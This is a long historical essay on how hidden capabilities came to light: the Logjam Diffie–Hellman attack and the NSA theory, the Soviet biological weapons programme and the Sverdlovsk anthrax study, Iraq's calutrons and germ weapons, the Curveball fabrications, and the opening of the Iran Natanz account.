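Many servers shared primes, because suitable ones take some effort to generate and programmers copied them from standards or built them into software. Mathematicians knew that an attacker could then reuse the most computationally demanding part of the work. Adrian and colleagues found that the people building the systems were largely unaware of this.

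They demonstrated the attack on 512-bit primes, which were left over from 1990s American export rules that limited the strength of encryption. Modern browsers no longer requested this weak encryption, but 8.4% of the encrypted websites among the million most popular still supported it. An attacker sitting between browser and server could request the weak version, relabel the server's reply as the normal one, and pass it on. As in the 1978 protocol, a message was missing a field. The server signed the prime it sent but not the type of encryption it had chosen, so the browser couldn't detect the switch.

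Preparation took about a week for each prime, and the team could then break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 92% used one of two primes. The team also decrypted its own test connections to the FBI's website, which had used a 512-bit prime until April 2015. It warned the main browser and server developers before going public on 20 May, and the browser makers began to reject such short primes.

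### Who could afford a 1024-bit prime

Most servers that used Diffie–Hellman relied on 1024-bit primes, which are far harder to attack. In spring 2015, Adrian and colleagues scanned the internet to see how many connections an eavesdropper could read after doing the preparatory computation for one such prime.

| Servers | Share exposed by one 1024-bit prime |
|---|---|
| Encrypted websites among the million most popular | 17.9% |
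| VPN servers, older protocol (IKEv1) | 66.1% |
| VPN servers, newer protocol (IKEv2) | 63.9% |
| SSH servers, used for remote logins | 25.7% |

A VPN (virtual private network) carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel over the public internet. The VPN and SSH figures refer to the same prime, which had been in published standards since 1998. The websites used a different prime, so an attacker targeting all three would have to do the preparation twice.

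The VPN figure may be too high. Paul Wouters, a developer of VPN software, objected in *66% of VPN's are not in fact broken* that some servers accept the weak prime at first and reject it after they identify the client. The scanner had no login credentials, so it never reached that stage. The percentages also leave out more than half of the machines that answered, because those machines refused every proposal the scanner made. But the scan offered only one type of cipher, so it could have missed some servers that preferred the weak prime. These limits don't change the basic finding that a very large number of servers depended on the same prime.

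Adrian and colleagues estimated that the preparation for one 1024-bit prime would take about as much computing as 45 million processor cores do in a year. They thought special-purpose chips could do it much more cheaply, with about $8 million of chips finishing the first main stage in a year. The second stage, which solves a very large system of equations, would need about $11 billion of ordinary supercomputers, but they optimistically assumed that custom chips could cut this cost by a factor of 80. That brought the total to hundreds of millions of dollars. The American government's codebreaking budget, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA), was $10.5 billion in 2012.

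These are rough numbers, extrapolated from smaller computations. In 2019 the team cut its estimate to about $13 million, partly because the software had improved. It cautioned that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. At $13 million, many more governments could afford the attack.

Computing discrete logarithms modulo a prime could take less computation for someone who had chosen the prime. In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) built a 1024-bit prime that looked random but had a hidden weakness, or trapdoor, and computed a discrete logarithm for it in a little over two months on a university cluster. Outsiders would find such a trapdoor very hard to detect, so they can't easily rule one out in a prime of unexplained origin.

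### Matching the estimate to leaked documents

*Der Spiegel* had published NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. The documents describe a system that decrypted VPN traffic on a large scale, but not the mathematics behind it. In slides for a talk, Adrian and colleagues compared the system's requirements with those of an attack on Diffie–Hellman, and the two lists are almost the same. Both require the messages from each side of the key exchange, the encrypted traffic that follows, and any password the two ends already share. Both also send the data to high-performance computers.

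The most telling detail is that the system needed both sides of the key exchange. The two sides can travel over different routes, and the documents describe the NSA's trouble pairing them. An agency that had planted malicious software in a VPN device could avoid this problem, and the documents treat such software as a separate method that doesn't need the key exchange. The system also worked by listening alone, and apparently against a wide range of devices that nobody had tampered with.

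This is reasonable evidence that the NSA could recover the key from a recorded key exchange, but weaker evidence that it did so by computing a discrete logarithm. A VPN device with a sabotaged random number generator, for example, might let an eavesdropper predict its secret number, and that attack would also start from the recorded exchange. The computer scientist Peter Gutmann, in a message quoted by Wouters (2015), objected that the specific successes mentioned in the leaked documents all involve methods such as stolen keys and backdoored hardware, which need no such computation.

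The scale of the system is also a little hard to reconcile with the theory. The documents give a target of 100,000 keys an hour, while Adrian and colleagues estimated that each 1024-bit logarithm would take 30 core-days even after the preparation. If every key needed its own logarithm, meeting the target would occupy about 72 million ordinary cores. Special chips could greatly reduce that number, and one key exchange can produce several traffic keys, so this doesn't refute the theory, but the NSA would have needed more than the one-off investment.

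Adrian and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation was "not dispositive". Through public analysis they could find the weakness, count the servers and estimate the price, but a price within the NSA's budget doesn't show that the agency paid it. Secret research has sometimes been ahead of public research, so the agency may also have had a method that outsiders did not know to look for. Even the circumstantial evidence came from an insider's leak, and proof would probably also have to come from inside, either from a document that identifies the method or from someone who worked on the system.

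## The Soviet biological weapons programme: two defectors and a field study

Adrian and colleagues could scan the servers whose traffic the NSA may have been reading, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could examine its biological weapons institutes. The treaty that outlawed the institutes' work gave no one the right to enter them.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or keeping biological weapons, but allows defensive work, such as making vaccines. The original British draft also banned research on such weapons and provided for verification. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to slides from a 2013 book presentation at CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. At about the same time, Soviet leaders were deciding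 to cheat. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates the secret decree that began the modern Soviet programme to 1971.

### An outbreak with two explanations

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with close ties to Soviet émigrés briefly reported a germ accident in Russia. The same month, the CIA relayed an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths but found too little evidence to blame stored weapons. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979 after fuller press stories appeared early in 1980. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called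 Compound 19.

Moscow replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. The explanation was plausible because anthrax had circulated among the region's livestock since before 1917. American analysts rejected it but couldn't disprove it, and they disagreed about what the accident meant. In a secret 1980 *Intelligence Assessment*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, an inter-agency committee saw a "high probability" that the Sverdlovsk site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented. It thought the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but that the evidence did not show current production.

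The analysts also got some things wrong. People kept dying for nearly two months, which seemed too long for inhaled anthrax, so the analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. In 1986 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that an explosion had probably released 10 kilograms of dried anthrax. Ken Alibek, a defector from the programme, later told PBS Frontline that workers had instead forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

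The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He noticed that the informants described no intestinal anthrax, although the American theory required some, and that most of them were repeating what Soviet doctors had said. He was also cautious because the same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigations he took part in had failed to substantiate the charge.

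In April 1988 Meselson, the best-known independent expert on the outbreak, arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States. They described 96 patients, of whom 79 had intestinal anthrax and 17 had caught it through the skin. All 64 who died had the intestinal form. Meselson called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible", though he still wanted a thorough investigation. In 1989, ten years after the outbreak, he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported this explanation, which was false.

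### Pasechnik's evidence stays secret

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik arrived unannounced at the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Zilinskas (2006) reports in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that British officials checked his identity and flew him to England within hours.

Britain and the United States already had a large file of intelligence that raised suspicions, but Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that their leaders found the evidence credible enough to act on only after Pasechnik defected. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said the earlier American estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". Many officials also assumed that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological weapons, a mistake Davis calls "nuclear blindness".

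Pasechnik could describe the nominally civilian Biopreparat from the inside, including its work on genetically engineered microbes. Satellites were of little use because a weapons laboratory looks much like any other from above. Most employees did not officially know what their work was for. According to the CISSM slides, outsiders heard that an institute did civilian research, people with some access heard that it worked on defences, and only those with a special clearance learned that the work was offensive. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, 30 of 4,200 staff had that clearance.

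Others guessed the secret but had nobody to tell. Smithson points out that censors reviewed everything the Soviet press printed, the KGB constantly spied on the programme's workers, and only a handful of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad. The programme therefore stayed secret, despite employing tens of thousands of people, until one of the few who understood it got out of the country.

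London and Washington then kept the secret themselves, apparently for mainly political reasons. They had other urgent business with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, including the future of Germany, and did not want to weaken him at home. Governments often keep such secrets to protect a source, as the later case of Iran shows, but Moscow already knew that Pasechnik had gone. President George H. W. Bush did not mention the germ programme when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. When the ambassadors protested in May 1990, the two governments made clear that they wanted no public discussion. Three days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject in a limousine, with only two interpreters present.

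Soviet officials were arguing among themselves by then. Hoffman published documents showing that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict Moscow's claims never to have had biological weapons, and a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the wording. When Alibek, still a Biopreparat official, brought Karpov the reply to the May protest, Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

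The private pressure led to visits in January 1991, when a British and American team went to four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had known well. The negotiations had taken so long that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors went home more suspicious than before, but the public heard nothing. It did not learn Pasechnik's name until Urban's interview in January 1993, more than three years after his debriefing began.

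### The Russian admissions and Alibek

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and he believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. As Russian president, he conceded the treaty violation in January 1992, according to Smithson, and in February he told Bush privately that the American accusations were right. In April he publicly ordered an end to the programme. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that the outbreak had a military cause.

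Another defector then reported that Pasechnik's old institute was still breaking the treaty, and Britain and the United States protested again in August. On 14 September 1992 they and Russia issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia said that it had stopped offensive research and would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. A Russian deputy foreign minister acknowledged that the offensive programme had run from 1946 until March 1992.

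Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States that autumn. Pasechnik had run one institute, but Alibek had been deputy director of Biopreparat and could see the whole programme. He described factories, plans for wartime production, and which diseases the military meant to use against which targets. By his own account, his debriefers didn't believe all of it. One American army scientist dismissed his description of microbes engineered to resist medicines as "sheer fantasy". Officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined the sessions.

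The two defectors showed that Western governments had badly underestimated the programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed 50,000 or more people at 52 sites at its height, with about 15,000 others in Defence Ministry institutes. Smithson estimates about 65,000 for the whole programme, and *Bioweapons from Russia* (Tucker, 1999) gives Alibek's figure of about 70,000. The Federation of American Scientists also quotes estimates nearer 40,000. The figures probably differ partly because sources disagree on whom to count, since Biopreparat also made ordinary medicines and Smithson assigns only about 30,000 of its staff to weapons.

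British and American teams made further visits in October 1993 and January 1994. They found large production plants in hardened buildings, chambers for testing germ aerosols, and space for weapons-filling lines. Kelly judges that the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites they covered, but produced no "smoking gun". Russia never let the teams into its military sites. It demanded matching visits to Western facilities and long lists of rules. The process petered out in 1996 with a Russian letter that Washington did not answer. Russian officials have since gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

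### Mapping the victims against the wind

Meselson had been asking Soviet officials to admit independent scientists to Sverdlovsk since before 1986. His team worked there in June 1992 and August 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), published in November 1994, traced the outbreak to Compound 19.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and the victims' relatives and friends to find out where each patient had been in early April 1979. This gave them usable data on 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived. The argument then went in four steps:

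1. Five patients lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, next door to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home every evening, so they had probably caught the disease in the daytime that week.
2. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors, and marked where each had probably spent the daytime that week. Of these, 57 fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip.
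3. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, the most distant of them 50 kilometres away.
4. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along this line for most of 2 April. It did so in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month. The first people fell ill on 4 April.

Researchers also had to explain how a release on a single day could cause an outbreak that lasted six weeks. Earlier estimates, based on very limited data, put the incubation period in humans at two to six days. But experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and cause illness up to about 90 days after exposure. The longest incubation period among the fatal cases in Sverdlovsk was 43 days, so proponents of the American theory no longer needed infected meat to explain the late deaths.

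Sceptics objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have made far more people ill close to the site than several kilometres away. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud spreads sideways as it travels. In their model, the dose along the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source. But the cloud also becomes about ten times wider, so the total dose across its width falls by only a factor of four.

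A Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, raised other objections in a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce. He said that people had fallen ill 50 kilometres away but nobody on the base had. The published data contradict both claims. The list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19, and people in the village 50 kilometres away told the team that only animals had caught anthrax there.

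Meselson told The Moscow Times that the study was "definitive proof". That seems a fair claim about the source of the outbreak, because several kinds of record agreed and the lead researcher had previously leaned towards a different explanation. But the proof came fifteen years after the outbreak, and the team could get it only because the government responsible had fallen and its successor let them in.

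### What the map could not settle

Vaccine researchers may need to handle live anthrax, so a tiny leak might have come from lawful work, while a leak of several kilograms would point to a weapons factory. The study could give only a very rough estimate of the amount released.

Meselson and colleagues used data from the pipe shop of a ceramics factory 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2% of the daytime workers caught anthrax. To estimate how many spores those workers had inhaled, the researchers needed to know how deadly a given dose is, but experiments on monkeys gave conflicting results.

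| Assumption | Dose that kills half of those exposed | Dose that kills 2% | Implied release |
|---|---|---|---|
| People vary widely in susceptibility | 8,000 spores | 9 spores | A few milligrams |
| Everyone is equally susceptible | 45,000 spores | About 1,300 spores | Nearly a gram |

The two 2% doses differ mostly because the rows make different assumptions about susceptibility. In the first row, one standard deviation in susceptibility corresponds to a factor of about 27 in dose. The most susceptible 2% of people are at least 2.05 standard deviations from the middle, so the dose that kills 2% is 8,000 / 27^2.05, or about 9 spores. In the second row, each spore has the same small chance of killing anyone who inhales it, so killing 2% of people takes far more spores.

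American specialists thought both answers were much too low. William Patrick, who had researched biological weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland for over 30 years, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimates. American intelligence analysts thought the release must have involved pounds of anthrax, while Smithson puts it at about 100 grams. Meselson and colleagues left open what the military had been doing at Compound 19 and why the anthrax escaped.

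The defectors could answer the first of these questions. Alibek said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale, which a vaccine project would not explain. He and Pasechnik also knew who gave the orders, how the institutes fitted together and what the weapons were for. The field study could not have revealed any of this, or the existence of Biopreparat, because it relied on the geographic pattern of deaths from an accident. If the filter had stayed in place, there would have been nothing to map. But anyone can recheck the study's wind records and case table, while much of what Alibek said rests on his word.

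### Doubts about Alibek

Some defectors mislead, as one did about Iraq, and even an honest defector may claim more than he knows. Critics accept most of what Alibek said about Biopreparat but dispute three of his claims or their implications.

The CIA and the Defense Department concluded that he exaggerated how much germ agent the Soviet Union could make, or did make, each year. Smithson replies that Western visitors later found very large capacity at plants such as Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in about ten months. This is good evidence of capacity but weaker evidence of actual output, because the Soviet Union built some of its plants as wartime reserves.

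A second dispute concerns the genetically engineered germs. Other former insiders have confirmed the research, so the debriefer who called it fantasy was wrong. It is less clear whether the engineered strains ever entered the arsenal. Smithson writes that the Soviet Union turned antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax into weapons, while the CISSM slides state that every agent it stockpiled was an older, unmodified type.

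The most serious doubt concerns Alibek's claim that the Soviet military had planned to put smallpox and plague in the warheads of the SS-18, an intercontinental missile that could reach American cities. According to the CISSM slides, the claim does not appear in the records of his debriefings, American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed, and work on it began in the 1970s but stalled. Davis, however, writes that missiles with plague warheads were available even before 1985, and notes that other accounts mention the SS-18 in this connection. Alibek was probably more reliable about the institutes he had helped to run than about the missile forces. The Russian Defence Ministry, which has never let outsiders into its main biological sites, presumably holds the records that could settle the question.

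## Iraq: inspectors, a defecting minister and a fabricated source

Russia could keep foreign visitors out of its military laboratories, but Iraq no longer could after its defeat in the Gulf War in February 1991. In April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and give them up under international supervision. The IAEA inspected the nuclear sites, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the biological and chemical weapons and the missiles. In theory the inspectors could enter any building in the country.

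### An enrichment method nobody was looking for

A uranium bomb needs metal rich in uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Most of the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Iraq's main way of separating them used machines called calutrons, which fire electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends their paths into curves, and the heavier atoms swing wider. For atoms of equal energy and charge, the radius of the curve grows with the square root of the mass:

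r₂₃₈ / r₂₃₅ = √(238/235) ≈ 1.006

Iraq's larger machines had a radius of one metre, so the two curves differed by about six millimetres, enough to catch the two kinds of atom in separate containers.

The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them as inefficient. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, describes a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with room for 70 large calutrons. Eight were running when the war began. At full capacity, the plant could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

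Iraq developed the machines at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the inspectors saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq had declared no nuclear material in the other buildings. The agency could have demanded a special inspection, but Davis and Kay found no record that any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had asked for one in Iraq or offered evidence to justify it. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

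The intelligence services had missed Iraq's calutrons. Export controls did not cover the magnets, vacuum parts and electronics that the machines need. Iraq ordered the iron cores from Europe in a rough shape that did not raise suspicion, and finished them at home. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts had ruled out calutrons because the machines were so slow in the 1940s. They expected centrifuges, which Iraq was also developing.

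The physicist Gsponer (2001) writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen this method. An earlier report, by Gsponer and Hurni (1995), traces the discovery to Iraqi interest in the technology at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, and discusses how hard it is to publish independent opinions on such matters. But Gsponer did not write up the discovery until four years after the news broke, so his account is weak evidence that academics could have exposed the programme. Iraqi officials also gave the inspectors a later date, saying they turned to enrichment after Israel bombed their reactor in 1981.

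### The summer of 1991

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no nuclear material usable in weapons, then admitted to having some when the IAEA queried this. The first inspectors arrived on 14 May. At Tuwaitha they found bombed buildings that had been stripped of equipment and, in places, wrecked further after the bombing. Iraq said that the plant at Tarmiya had been making transformers, but the inspectors noticed that it had a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which a transformer factory would not need.

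While the first inspection team was still in Iraq, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled and said he had worked on an enormous electromagnetic separation project. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. Veterans of the American wartime calutron programme then studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The engineer's account explained both the electricity supply and the discs, which were magnet parts.

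The second team had to find the magnets in Iraq's possession. On 23 June guards at a military site at Abu Ghraib refused entry to the inspectors, who could hear heavy machinery moving inside. When the guards admitted them three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another site, near Fallujah. Guards stopped them again, but some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove round to intercept the convoy and photographed the equipment. Iraqi security men shot at the photographers and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme.

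Outside governments therefore learned of the calutrons in the second half of May. The photographs gave strong evidence on 28 June, Iraq confessed nine days later, and the story was in the news by July. The process took about seven weeks, compared with two and a half years for the Soviet germ programme.

Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. *Lessons from Iraq*, by the American energy research institute RMI, maintains that only a wartime defector exposed Iraq. At an IAEA board meeting, a governor congratulated the agency's staff on uncovering the programme. Both accounts leave out too much. The inspectors had found a strange building without knowing its purpose. The engineer could explain what it was for, but apparently had no magnet to show as evidence. The inspectors also needed aerial photographs to know where to look, and they gained access only because Iraq had lost the war.

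In September the inspectors again followed a defector's tip, this time to papers on the design of the bomb. A senior Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector had identified the building in Baghdad, and the room, where Iraq kept them. Iraq had been denying that it had designed any weapon. The inspectors found the papers, and Iraqi forces then held the team in a car park for four days to stop it leaving with documents.

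The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that the agency's board found on 18 July that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. Enriching uranium does not breach such an agreement if the state declares the material and lets inspectors check it. But Iraq had hidden nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium. It had also secretly irradiated fuel in a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting, and extracted about three grams of plutonium. In August the Security Council held in Resolution 707 that this breach also violated Iraq's commitments under the NPT, as the British Iraq Inquiry recounts in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. The Council treated Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors separately, as a material breach of Resolution 687.

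### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

The biological programme stayed hidden for four more years. American and Israeli intelligence had suspected its existence since the late 1980s, but Smithson reports that they failed to identify its main factory, Al Hakam, and bombers did not attack it during the war. About 500 people worked on the programme, far fewer than worked on the Soviet one. In the summer of 1991 its head of research made scientists sign a document accepting that they would be executed if they talked.

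Iraq told UNSCOM that it had done only basic research, with ten staff who produced ten papers. The inspectors could not find a witness to contradict this, so they worked from purchases. Their main evidence was growth medium, the nutrient that laboratories feed to bacteria. The report that the United Nations (1995) published in April, four months before Kamel defected, sets out the reasoning:

1. Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988 and said it was for diagnostic tests in hospitals.
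2. By Iraq's own figures its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years, so the hospitals could have used about one tonne before the guarantee ran out. The shipment was almost two centuries' supply.
3. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals buy packs of a kilogram or less, because it spoils quickly once opened. The shipment also lacked the types that hospitals use most, but suited anthrax and botulinum, two known weapons agents.
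4. About 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said that it had sent them to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them after the war, together with the paperwork. It had sent none to areas without riots, such as Baghdad, and never replaced the losses, although it still had plenty in store.

Iraq produced delivery documents and later admitted that it had "recreated" them. Other purchases also suggested a germ weapons programme. A spray dryer could make particles of one to ten micrometres, the right size for a germ weapon but not for the pesticide Iraq said it was making. Al Hakam, supposedly an animal-feed plant, had expensive air filters of the kind used for infectious material.

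UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had made biological agents for weapons. This was a strong inference, and a reader can redo the arithmetic, as with the academic work on hardware and protocols. But to collect the numbers, UNSCOM needed inspectors in Iraq and information from suppliers, and a university laboratory would have had neither.

### Before and after the defection

On 7 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad for Jordan. He had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods. A common account credits Kamel, rather than the inspectors, with exposing the germ weapons. The dates show how accurate that account is.

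| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1992 | Iraq admits only to a "defensive" biological programme |
| April 1995 | UNSCOM reports the missing growth medium to the Security Council |
| 1 July 1995 | Iraq admits that it produced biological agents for offensive use, but denies putting them into weapons |
| 4 August 1995 | Iraq hands over a full written account, which still denies any weapons |
| 7 August 1995 | Kamel leaves Baghdad and reaches Amman the next day |
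| 17 August 1995 | Iraq admits to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
| 20 August 1995 | UNSCOM collects more than half a million pages of documents from a chicken farm |

Iraq admitted its offensive biological weapons programme five weeks before Kamel defected. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* credits UNSCOM's own investigations, as one would expect, and the inspectors' evidence probably did make denial useless. But Iraq also had a political reason to admit the programme, because it wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions. It had offered to settle the biological question if the inspectors closed the other files.

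Iraq disclosed the weapons themselves only after Kamel defected, but the disclosure did not come from his testimony. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) shows that Iraq invited UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, back to Baghdad within a week, blamed Kamel for hiding the information, and disclosed the filled bombs before Ekéus had met him. An Iraqi general also directed Ekéus to the chicken farm, on land that he said belonged to Kamel. The government evidently expected Kamel to talk and wanted to disclose the information before he did.

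His departure mattered more in areas where the inspectors thought they had nearly finished. In June 1995 UNSCOM had reported that most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete. After the defection, Iraq admitted that it had built its own engines for Scud-type missiles. Partly to conceal this work, it had claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles instead of 83. Confronted with papers from the farm, it also admitted to a much larger programme for VX, a nerve agent. Iraq had threatened to stop cooperating on 31 August, but it dropped that deadline a week after Kamel left. Without him, the inspections might have ended with Iraq still denying that it had any biological weapons.

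Iraq's legal position on biological weapons was more complicated than on nuclear ones. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, so the convention's prohibitions did not fully bind Iraq when it filled the bombs. Resolution 687 did bind Iraq from April 1991. Iraq broke the resolution by making false declarations and by secretly destroying weapons that summer without the required international supervision.

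### What Kamel said about the weapons

When Ekéus and two colleagues interviewed Kamel in Amman, he told them that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections began, and that he himself had ordered the chemical ones destroyed. UNSCOM did not publish the interview. It had good reason not to take his word, since Iraq had already used false claims of destruction as a cover. Iraq had also destroyed weapons without witnesses, which made the truth very difficult to confirm.

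American leaders later cited Kamel's defection without mentioning his claim that the weapons no longer existed. In a speech in October 2002, President George W. Bush said that after the head of Iraq's military industries defected, Iraq had to admit producing more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents. But Iraq had first admitted production on 1 July 1995, before Kamel defected. *Newsweek* reported Kamel's claim in February 2003, less than a month before the invasion. Kamel could not elaborate, because he had been killed after returning to Iraq in February 1996. Smithson's history of the programme supports his claim, recording that his subordinates deactivated the germ agents in 1991 and blew up the munitions.

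### Curveball

In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer later known by the code name Curveball, sought asylum in Germany. From early 2000 he told the German intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making germ weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. He claimed that he had worked on the project and had been present in 1998 when an accident killed twelve people.

The BND passed his account to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on it. American analysts used these reports in their 2002 estimate. According to Smithson, they concluded that Iraq had seven mobile units that could, within days, make as much agent as the whole country had produced before the Gulf War. They had "high confidence" that the biological programme was active. On 5 February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the mobile laboratories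 to the Security Council as part of the case for war.

Several people already doubted Curveball. The BND would not let the Americans question him. The one American official who had met him, a doctor on loan to the CIA, suspected he had a drinking problem and warned colleagues the day before Powell's speech against relying on him. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said he had passed on a German official's 2002 warning that Curveball might be a fabricator. The CIA's director, George Tenet, denied receiving it. But even in Tenet's account, as Hansen (2011) summarises it in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, nobody had settled serious questions about the source before Powell spoke.

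After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no mobile laboratories and no active biological programme. Such a programme would have breached Resolution 687 and, by then, the Biological Weapons Convention. A commission appointed by Bush reported in March 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on mobile laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he had invented it. In February 2011 al-Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. He also said that his former boss, interviewed by the BND in 2000, had denied that the trucks existed.

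### Why defectors' reports can be false

Al-Janabi's political motive is plausible, but it is also the one that flatters him most. He was seeking asylum when he began talking, he received it, and the BND later supported him financially. Someone in that position gains more by offering an important secret than by describing an ordinary career. Exile groups can also have political motives. The Iraqi National Congress, which wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam, introduced American officials to another man who described mobile laboratories. The Defense Intelligence Agency labeled him a fabricator in May 2002, yet his claims still appeared in the estimate that autumn and in Powell's speech, where they seemed to confirm Curveball's.

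Officials can also misjudge what a source tells them. American officials at first dismissed Alibek's true account of Soviet genetic engineering as fantasy. They made little use of Kamel's true statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but accepted Curveball's false account. In all three cases they seem to have judged the report partly by how well it fitted what they already believed. When satellite images showed a wall where Curveball had said the trucks drove in and out, analysts assumed Iraq had put it up to deceive them.

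Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct. Any laboratory can repeat a published attack on a processor, but the people best placed to spot a mistake in Curveball's story, such as his former colleagues and experienced UN inspectors, could not read what he had said. Most of the analysts who could read it did not know who he was and could not question him. Hansen points out that a service that gets its information from a foreign partner is one step removed from checking the source. A reader who doesn't know that almost 100 reports came from one man can also mistake them for a large body of evidence. Secrecy may be needed to protect a real defector's relatives at home, but it makes an invented story just as hard to check.

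The engineer who fled in May 1991 could also have been lying, but within about six weeks inspectors had compared his account with the buildings at Tarmiya and photographed the magnets on the trucks. Curveball told his story while Iraq was closed to UN inspectors, who left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In February 2003, a few days after Powell's speech, they reached the site he had described and found no sign of mobile laboratories. The invasion began the following month.

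## Iran: a dissident group, spies and the cost of revealing sources

In February 2003, the month of Powell's speech on Iraq, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited a half-built plant near Natanz in central Iran. Iran meant to enrich uranium there with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The plant existed, unlike the trucks Curveball had described. An exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), had told the public about it six months earlier, but American intelligence had already suspected it by then.

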